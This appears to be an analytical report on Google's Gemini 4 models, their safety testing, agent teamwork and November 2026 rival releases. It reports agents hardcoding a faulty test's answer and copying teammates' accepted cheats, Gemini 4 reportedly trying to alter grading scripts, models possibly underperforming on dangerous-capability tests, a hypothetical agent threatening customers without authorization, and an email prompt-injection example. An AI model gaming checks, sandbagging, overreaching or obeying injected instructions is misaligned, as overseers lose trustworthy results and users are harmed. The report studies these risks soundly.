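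Google has published some impressive results from teams of agents. Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork* presents work that teams did with human experts on open problems in mathematics, chemistry and systems software. Dent (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*, reported that in October four Argon agents defeated the Ender Dragon, the final boss of the video game Minecraft, by sharing tips and mistakes and warning each other about threats. But a team's success doesn't show that one agent would have failed. A fair comparison would give a single agent as many tokens as the whole team used, because extra reasoning and attempts can help it too.

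### Can cheating spread through a team?

Agents that read one another's work can copy its faults. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly.

Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test had the wrong expected answer, such as 7 when the correct result was 8. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code and failing that test, or by stopping to report the fault. It could also cheat by adding a line that returned 7 for that one input, although the instructions forbade this.

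When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of submissions, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Other models reacted differently in a later experiment. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% once the record held one accepted cheat, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

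Vaid tested no Gemini model and used a purpose-built harness instead of Antigravity, so the study doesn't show how often an Antigravity swarm would cheat. Google found that Carbon, working alone, tried to cheat on 0.4% of Terminal-Bench tasks, but that doesn't show that a swarm would rarely cheat, because Luna also cheated rarely when alone. However, every problem in the study had a test that could be passed only by cheating, and agents in ordinary projects should face such tests much less often.

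The findings are still relevant to `/swarm` because its agents share a message board and rely on a verifier. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. So even if a verifier catches a cheat, other agents may still cheat if they can read the code.

A warning message from an honest agent can also help, but it seems to work much better before the system has approved the cheat. When an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed a cheat without a label, but 82% did if the cheat was marked as accepted.

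For large code migrations, `/teamwork` checks the new code against the original, unchanged tests, so an agent can't rewrite a test to make it pass. That wouldn't stop the cheat in Vaid's example, where the agent leaves the test alone and writes code to match the test's mistake. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. The clinic's developer could keep a few dates hidden from the agents and try them on the French booking page before accepting the work.

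## What did Google find when it tested Gemini 4 for dangerous behaviour?

Google found no significant speedup in AI research as a whole, although AI now does some parts of the work. Google reportedly could not rule out that Argon had reached the company's critical levels for biological weapons and cyberattack. Nearly all the public evidence concerns Argon, which Google is about to retire.

### How Google decides what counts as dangerous

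Google tests its most advanced models under a policy called the Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind published the first version in May 2024 and the current one, 3.1, on 17 April 2026. The policy is built around critical capability levels, which version 3.0 defined as levels at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm".

To set a level, Google works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need. For example, if someone wanted to use a chatbot to stop people evacuating before a flood, the model would have to change what large numbers of people believe and do, so the level would describe that ability. Writing one convincing leaflet wouldn't be enough, since a person can already do that.

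Three sets of levels cover deliberate misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Others cover AI research, because a model that greatly accelerated this research could make AI advance too fast for people to keep it safe.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also had critical levels for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Version 3.1 instead lists a "tracked" level for stealth (the ability to avoid oversight) and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested). Google DeepMind (2025) added tracked levels for certain risks in an April 2026 update to its article on the policy. Google therefore seems to have moved this risk out of the critical category, though it still assesses it.

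Google also runs early-warning tests, with alert thresholds set so that a model should cross them before it reaches a critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top Gemini model before Argon, had already crossed the alert threshold for cyberattack. According to its model card, quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyzes technology companies' policies, it is better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro but still short of the critical level.

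### Weapons, cyberattack and manipulation

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and covers these areas:

| Area | Main concern | Levels assessed | Separate section on outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | The model helps someone develop or use one | Critical and tracked | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | The model helps attackers | Critical | Yes |
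| Harmful manipulation | The model changes people's beliefs or behavior in harmful ways | Critical | Yes |
| Loss of control, including AI research | People can no longer direct or stop AI systems | Critical and tracked | No |

Outside testing is valuable because Google has a commercial interest in finding its own models safe. Google has no separate section on outside testing for loss of control, but outsiders may still have examined the subject, since Google also describes independent testing and work with third parties more generally.

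Google reportedly could not rule out that Argon had reached the critical levels for biological weapons and cyberattack, which is weaker than finding that it had. A test can show that a model is clearly below or above a level, but it can also be inconclusive. If Google couldn't rule out the critical levels, the cautious response would be to apply the safeguards as if Argon had reached them. Being unable to rule out the cyberattack level would still be a notable change from February, when Google could state that 3.1 Pro was below it.

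Argon also reportedly solved all 12 simulated attacks in one test. Like the finding about the critical levels, this is secondhand. If it is right, the test is too easy to measure further progress, because a stronger model couldn't score higher. Argon could still fail at similar attacks, since a model that succeeds 80% of the time would solve all 12 about 7% of the time.

Google's assessment of the critical level for manipulation takes up about 11 pages, roughly twice as many as for CBRN weapons, possibly because manipulation is hard to measure without human volunteers. Researchers might have one group discuss a subject with the model and another read an ordinary article, then compare how many people change their minds. An effect too small to detect in such a study could still matter in a popular product. If conversations with a model changed the behavior of one person in 200, that would be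 50,000 people out of 10 million.

#### Could the tests underestimate the model?

A model with a dangerous ability can still score low on a test if the testers don't get its best performance. Google calls trying to get that performance "elicitation", and describes it separately for cybersecurity and manipulation. It can involve giving the model better tools, clearer instructions or more attempts.

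A model could also recognize that it is being tested and do worse on purpose. This matters most in tests for dangerous behaviour, where a poor performance makes a model look safe, whereas on an ordinary coding benchmark it would only make the model look less useful. Google addresses this possibility in its assessment of CBRN weapons.

### Did Argon speed up AI research?

Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research. It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

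These are consistent because the slowest parts of a project limit how much the whole can speed up. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: three to write code, four to run experiments, and three to choose the experiments and interpret the results. If an AI model makes the coding five times as fast, the project still takes 7.6 weeks. Even if the code appeared instantly, it would take seven. The researchers' daily work would change a lot, but the laboratory wouldn't produce results several times as fast.

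This conclusion could change quickly. If models also became good at choosing experiments, they would speed up a part of the project that now needs people. Google's finding dates from October, before it released Carbon, which it describes as better at long engineering projects.

Google assessed loss of control separately and included a section on the assessment's key assumptions. Those assumptions deserve as much attention as the conclusion. For example, an argument that people would notice a problem in time could fail if the model can hide more than the argument assumes.

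### Cheating and shortcuts

A model can have dangerous abilities without tending to misuse them, so Google also assessed Argon's behaviour for "specification gaming, cheating and overreach".

Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce the number of overdue invoices. If the agent changes the due dates, it is gaming the specification, because the number falls without any customer paying. If it threatens customers with legal action that nobody authorized, it is overreaching.

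During training, Gemini 4 reportedly tried to alter grading scripts, the programs that mark a model's work. A model that changes its grading script can get a high mark without solving the problem. If the developers don't notice, training rewards the cheating and makes it more likely. How serious these attempts were depends on how often they happened and whether any succeeded.

Cheating also affects published benchmark scores. On its Gemini page, Google DeepMind describes the Terminal-Bench 4.1 scores for Neon and Hydrogen as "cheating-adjusted" but doesn't define the term. It probably means that a task doesn't count as solved if the agent cheated. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, four by cheating. Counting those four as failures gives 66%, while leaving them out gives 66 out of 96, or almost 69%. The choice of method could therefore matter more than the 0.6-point gap between Neon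 and Claude Opus 5.5 on this test.

An adjusted score also doesn't show how often a model cheats. An agent that never cheated and solved 66 tasks would get the same 66% as the one that cheated four times. A company choosing an agent to work unsupervised would want both the score and the cheating rate.

Google's published rates are hard to compare. Carbon's 0.4% rate on Terminal-Bench could reflect a single attempt to cheat if Google ran each of the 66 tasks four times, and one attempt is too few to estimate a rate well. People sometimes claim a shortcut-taking rate of 2.45% for Neon, but Google DeepMind doesn't give that number on its Gemini page. Even if it's correct, it doesn't show that Neon cheats six times as often as Carbon, because a "shortcut" may include much milder behavior and the tasks may have differed.

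### What safeguards did Google add?

Google DeepMind says it designed Argon to refuse harmful requests while still helping with legitimate research that could be misused. This is difficult in biology, where a medical student and a would-be poisoner might both ask how a toxin affects the body.

Google tested the safeguards against misuse in two ways. Coverage tests check whether the safeguards apply to the full range of harmful requests they are meant to stop. Robustness tests check whether the safeguards still work when someone tries to get around them. Both cover cybersecurity and CBRN risks, but neither has a separate section on manipulation. A safeguard against manipulation might be harder to design, because a request for harmful propaganda can look much like a request for an advertisement.

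Google DeepMind also calls Argon its "most resilient model yet" against indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will read. For example, an agent sorting email might open a message that secretly tells it to "forward all invoices to this address". The claim compares Argon only with Google's earlier models, and the page gives no success rate for such attacks. An agent that can send email or spend money may therefore still need a person's approval for those actions.

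Google monitors Argon for signs of misalignment and stops it when necessary. It is also strengthening the isolated computer environments where it trains and tests models, and says it seals them before high-risk work begins.

### Did Google test the newer models again?

There is little public evidence about what Google retested for Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. The safety section of its Gemini page discusses only Argon. Google DeepMind's index of model cards doesn't show whether the other three have cards, because its latest entry predates their general release.

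The US government may also have tested Carbon as part of the voluntary pre-release testing that Google cited in October. That is a good sign, but no results have been published.

The new model cards may rely on Argon's for some details. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the model's architecture, training data and data processing. But Google updated the cyber findings, reporting that 3.1 Pro had become more capable. If Google does the same for Carbon, which it reportedly based on Argon, it may say little about the design but should report new results for dangerous abilities.

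New results would be useful for each of the three models, for different reasons:

- **Carbon** is better at security work. It scored 54.8% on the security benchmark ExploitGym, compared with Argon's 42.0%. If Argon was already too close to the critical level for Google to rule it out, Carbon would be harder still to clear.
- **Hydrogen** is cheap and reaches far more people. At current prices, the money that buys one output token from Argon buys about 2.7 from Hydrogen, so someone can afford more attempts at a task. It is also the default model in AI Mode and is free in the Gemini app, which makes its tests for manipulation especially important.
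- **Neon** is close to Carbon in ability and costs less. It scored 90.5% on the flaw-finding test SEC-bench Pro, compared with Carbon's 88.2%.

Argon's safety results don't automatically apply to Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, even if all three descend from it. Further training can give a model new abilities and weaken habits such as refusing harmful requests. Google's figures for cheating and unsupported claims differ between Gemini models.

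### The Fairwind Program and the cyber versions

Google classes the Fairwind Program, its scheme for vetted cybersecurity defenders, as a safety measure and describes it under "Trusted Access" in the Argon report.

The Fairwind program is meant to solve a problem with guardrails. A hospital's security team can't repair every flaw at once, so it may need to know whether an attacker could exploit a particular one. An ordinary version of the model might refuse to help because it can't tell the team from an attacker. Under Fairwind, Google takes over part of that judgment by checking who the customer is.

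Google gave approved defenders access to Argon without cyber guardrails at launch, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026). Google also claimed that Argon had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). The program is meant to produce results like this, but one success doesn't show how often the model finds serious flaws or how many false alarms it raises.

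The safety of the separate cyber versions of Argon, Carbon and Neon depends heavily on Google's vetting. These versions lack guardrails that could limit the damage if an attacker gained access to an approved company's account.

### Is early access for defenders a good idea?

Early access lets defenders repair flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them. It also gives Google time to improve the public version. Franzen reported that Google wanted defenders' feedback on Carbon before releasing it widely.

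One objection is that the head start was short, at 13 days for both Argon and Carbon. Finding a flaw may take only hours, but the software's maker has to write and test a fix, and every customer has to install it. A hospital may not be able to restart its systems until a planned maintenance period. Thirteen days would help with some flaws but leave many unfixed.

Early access also favors organizations that Google knows and trusts. A large security company probably has a better chance of approval than a volunteer who maintains a widely used program alone, though that program may need the help more. Meanwhile, outsiders can't check Google's claims about the model.

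Google gave defenders no head start with Neon, even though it scored slightly higher than Carbon on SEC-bench Pro. Google could reasonably argue that defenders already had Carbon, so Neon added little that attackers could use. It may also have applied Carbon's guardrails to Neon. If those were its reasons, the decision depended on comparing the two models' abilities and safeguards, and publishing that comparison would let others judge the decision.

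### Has Google published enough?

Critics have complained before about Google's safety documents. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Critics said this broke commitments the company had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google later published a six-page model card, which Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called "meager". According to Fortune, Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report when it made the final model family available.

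Google did much better with Argon, publishing the long safety report in the month of the model's public release. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to safety and security on release day. The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore doesn't apply to Argon in the same form.

It could still apply to the models that followed. Google released three in nine days in November, and assessing each one thoroughly takes time. Once Carbon takes over Argon's requests on 15 December, most developers will no longer be able to use Argon, the model covered by Google's detailed report. They will need equally detailed results for Carbon.

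## How did the releases compare with rivals' models that month?

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the strongest public models released in November, but they cost twice as much per token as Carbon. At lower prices the results were mixed. Four companies released eight models between 9 and 18 November, so some of their published comparisons were out of date within days. September had two similarly busy periods.

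### What came out, and who could use it

| Date | Developer | Model | Intended use | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | The hardest coding, science and finance work | Paying subscribers and developers |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Cybersecurity and biomedical research | Approved organizations |
| 10 November | Google | Carbon | Long engineering and security work | Ultra subscribers, paying developers, businesses |
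| 12 November | Google | Hydrogen | Fast everyday work | Everyone |
| 16 November | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Office, creative and research work | Alibaba's API and apps |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Complex professional and scientific work | Paying subscribers and developers |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | Everyday work | Paying subscribers and developers |
| 18 November | Google | Neon | Complex, frequent work | Pro and Ultra subscribers, paying developers, businesses |

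Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If Fable's safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, an older and weaker Claude model usually answers instead. Mythos lacks those safeguards, so Anthropic vets the organizations that use it, much as Google does for its cyber versions.

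OpenAI also restricted its new models, both of which meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026) reports that the tighter safeguards also block some legitimate research into software flaws.

Alibaba restricted Qwen4-Max differently, by keeping its weights private. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Alibaba had published the weights of its previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba still discloses more about the new model's design than Google does about Gemini 4. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 71 billion of them for each token, according to a Korean forum summary, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026).

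### Which models compete on price?

The prices below are per million tokens. The last column shows what the software repair job from the section on costs (2.1 million tokens, mostly cached) would cost at these prices, excluding any charge for saving text to the cache.

| Price group | Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Repair job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | **$7.84** |
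| High | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | **$7.52** |
| Middle | Carbon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | **$3.92** |
| Middle | Neon | $3.00 | $0.15 | $15.00 | **$2.94** |
| Low | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | **$1.96** |
| Low | Hydrogen | $1.50 | $0.075 | $7.50 | **$1.47** |
| Low | Qwen4-Max | $1.50 | $0.075 | $4.50 | **$1.17** |

The rivals' rates come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and a price tracker, *Qwen4 Max API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Mythos 5.2 has the same input and output prices as Fable. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, belongs in the middle group because its input and output prices match Carbon's.

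Carbon was in the low-priced group until 30 November. For two weeks, its introductory rates per token were the same as Sol's. Carbon now costs twice as much as Sol.

OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, the test of long professional tasks, at 5% of the cost. The two models have the same input and output prices, so Fable must have used far more tokens. The score gap also calls for caution because, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), Fable's result leaves out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

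### How good were they?

#### Google's models against the expensive ones

Neon ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind Fable in first place and GPT-6.2 Astra in second. The weekly newsletter *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Astra three points behind Fable, so Neon must be at least about three points behind Fable.

Google left Fable 5.2 out of Neon's benchmark table, but Google's and Anthropic's tables share four benchmarks and both include Opus 5.5. The table below shows how many points each model scored above or below Opus in the same developer's table. Carbon's figures come from Anthropic.

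| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | Carbon | Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | **+3.6** | −4.4 | −1.1 |
| AutomationBench (office work) | +8.9 | +11.4 | **+13.8** |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | **+15.9** | +6.1 | +7.2 |
| Chartography (reading charts) | **+9.0** | +8.1 | +7.2 |

Fable is clearly ahead on scientific work and somewhat ahead on coding, while Google's models are better at office work that spans several apps. Carbon might do better on FrontierCode than its listed score, because Anthropic lists Carbon's score at medium effort. But Fable also leads 69.9% to 61.2% on FrontierSWE, which tests the kind of large project Google recommends Carbon for.

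Carbon seems close to the top on Agents' Last Exam. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which has 73.1% in Google's table. If everyone ran the test the same way, GPT-6.2 Astra would be at about 78%, compared with 77% for Carbon and 73% for Fable.

#### The cheaper models

Sol looks stronger than Hydrogen, although it costs a third more per token. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, Sol scored 4.3 points below Opus and Hydrogen scored 8.8 below. Qwen4-Max was 11.1 points below Opus on the previous version of the test, judging by scores in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026).

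Alibaba's own results are also mixed. Qwen4-Max came first on only four of the 16 benchmarks for which Alibaba published results. The model's main improvement is in cost. On Work360, Alibaba's internal test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. The new model used 24 to 35% fewer tokens, and Alibaba had cut its prices.

### How long did the launch tables stay current?

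Three of the six launch tables were out of date within two weeks because rivals had released new versions of models listed in them.

| Table for | Published | First rival model replaced | Days current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 28 October | Fable 5.1, on 9 November | 12 |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | GPT-6 Astra, on 17 November | 8 |
| Hydrogen | 12 November | None by 5 December | At least 23 |
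| Qwen4-Max | 16 November | Fable 5.1, a week earlier | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | None by 5 December | At least 18 |
| Neon | 18 November | None by 5 December | At least 17 |

Carbon's table was therefore already out of date at the model's general release, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra a week later.

In Google's table, Carbon beat Fable 5.1 on all 13 benchmarks for which both had scores, but in Anthropic's table it beat the newer Fable 5.2 on only one of seven. Carbon also lost its 1.5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, where OpenAI reports a nine-point improvement for the new Astra.

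Developers' tables can also give different scores for the same model. Google gave Fable 5.1 a score of 76.8% on OSWorld, the computer-use test, and Anthropic gave it 83.5%. Carbon scored 81.5%, which is higher than Google's figure for Fable 5.1 but lower than Anthropic's. The developers may have used different settings or subsets of the tasks.

Neon's table includes 17 scores for GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI had released the day before, so the table was up to date for the rivals it covered. Both the date of a table and the models missing from it matter to a buyer.

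### Was November unusual?

Several companies had released models close together earlier in the year. In July, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta all did so within a few weeks, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, reported. September then had two clusters:

| Period | Main launches | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| First week of September | Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Muse Spark 1.3 | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta |
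| 22 to 29 September | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 9 to 18 November | Fable and Mythos 5.2, Carbon, Hydrogen, Qwen4-Max, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Neon | Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, OpenAI |

The September dates come partly from Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and the newsletter Last Week in AI (2026). Google also announced Argon on 30 September, but limited access to vetted defenders.

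If models released together count as one launch, November had six launches in ten days, while the two September clusters had four each in about a week. November involved the same number of companies as early September, so it was the biggest of the three clusters mainly because Google released three models.

A cluster like this could arise by chance. These companies made at least 16 launches between September and November, including Argon and GPT-6.1 Terra. If the dates were random, there would be about a one-in-six chance that some ten-day period contained six or more launches. This estimate is rough because Google presumably planned its three releases together.

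### Why did so many models arrive together?

The best evidence of competition is in the prices. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 for input and $50 for output. Anthropic cut its prices to $8 and $40 with Fable 5.2, and eight days later OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. Last Week in AI had described a similar race to release "smarter and cheaper models" in September.

The timing doesn't show that the companies chose their release dates in response to one another. Bloomberg called Qwen4-Max a "riposte to US rivals", but Alibaba opened its preview two days after Fable 5.2 came out, which is too little time to train a model of that size. A company can still time a release by holding back a finished model or hurrying the last stages of development.

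Anthropic and OpenAI both released flagships in the first week of September, and both took about ten or eleven weeks to release the next version. Companies that start together and work at a similar speed will keep releasing models close together, even if they ignore each other.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but called it off because the model didn't reliably stay within its authority in internal tests. Google held back Carbon's wider release while it took part in US government testing. Otherwise, at least Carbon might have come out in October, and November would have looked less crowded.

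Companies may want to launch models in November, before American Thanksgiving or before customers set next year's budgets. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November last year and Neon on the same date this year. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, ten days after releasing Fable 5.2. This timing fits a year-end explanation, but without a statement from the companies, that explanation is conjecture.

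On 5 November, the evaluation organization METR published an assessment of how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the acceleration as dramatic and reports similar but "less alarming" evidence from OpenAI. Google found no significant speedup in AI research as a whole when it assessed Argon in October. Faster research could explain why companies release more models in a year, but it would not explain why six launches fell in the same ten days.

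Development times and delays seem the most convincing explanations for the dates, and competition for the price cuts.

### Can testing keep up?

Buyers were already struggling to keep up with AI labs in September. The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026) argued that the pressure fell on "whoever has to pick one". On 30 November, Stathopoulos and Smith (2026) recommended in *This Week in AI* that organizations test models on their own work.

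Telling Carbon reliably from Argon would take about 900 runs of Carbon. At paddo's half hour per fix, doing them one after another would take almost 19 days, longer than Carbon's launch table stayed current. A company could do the runs in parallel, but it would still have to pay for them all.

Reviewers had a similar problem with GPT-6.2. Some early testers complained that the models got stuck in loops or gave up too soon. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that some reviewers had missed substantial changes made in the last three or four days before launch. If so, those reviews partly describe models that customers never got, and the late changes also raise the question of how much safety testing OpenAI repeated.

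On launch day, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the models' safety tests, covering biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic says it tests its models extensively, and it also published a system card for Fable 5.2. These documents are useful, but outsiders who first see them on launch day can't check the findings before the public gets the model.

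There is some evidence that testing can still slow a company down. OpenAI gave up a flagship release when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The US government has also intervened. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request so that officials could assess it, and Anthropic had to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over national security concerns.

Observers disagree about how much time remains to improve this system. Mowshowitz wrote that AI capabilities were advancing "scary fast" and that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year. Hashim and colleagues report that some people in AI safety have given up on a policy solution, and argue that it is too early to do so.
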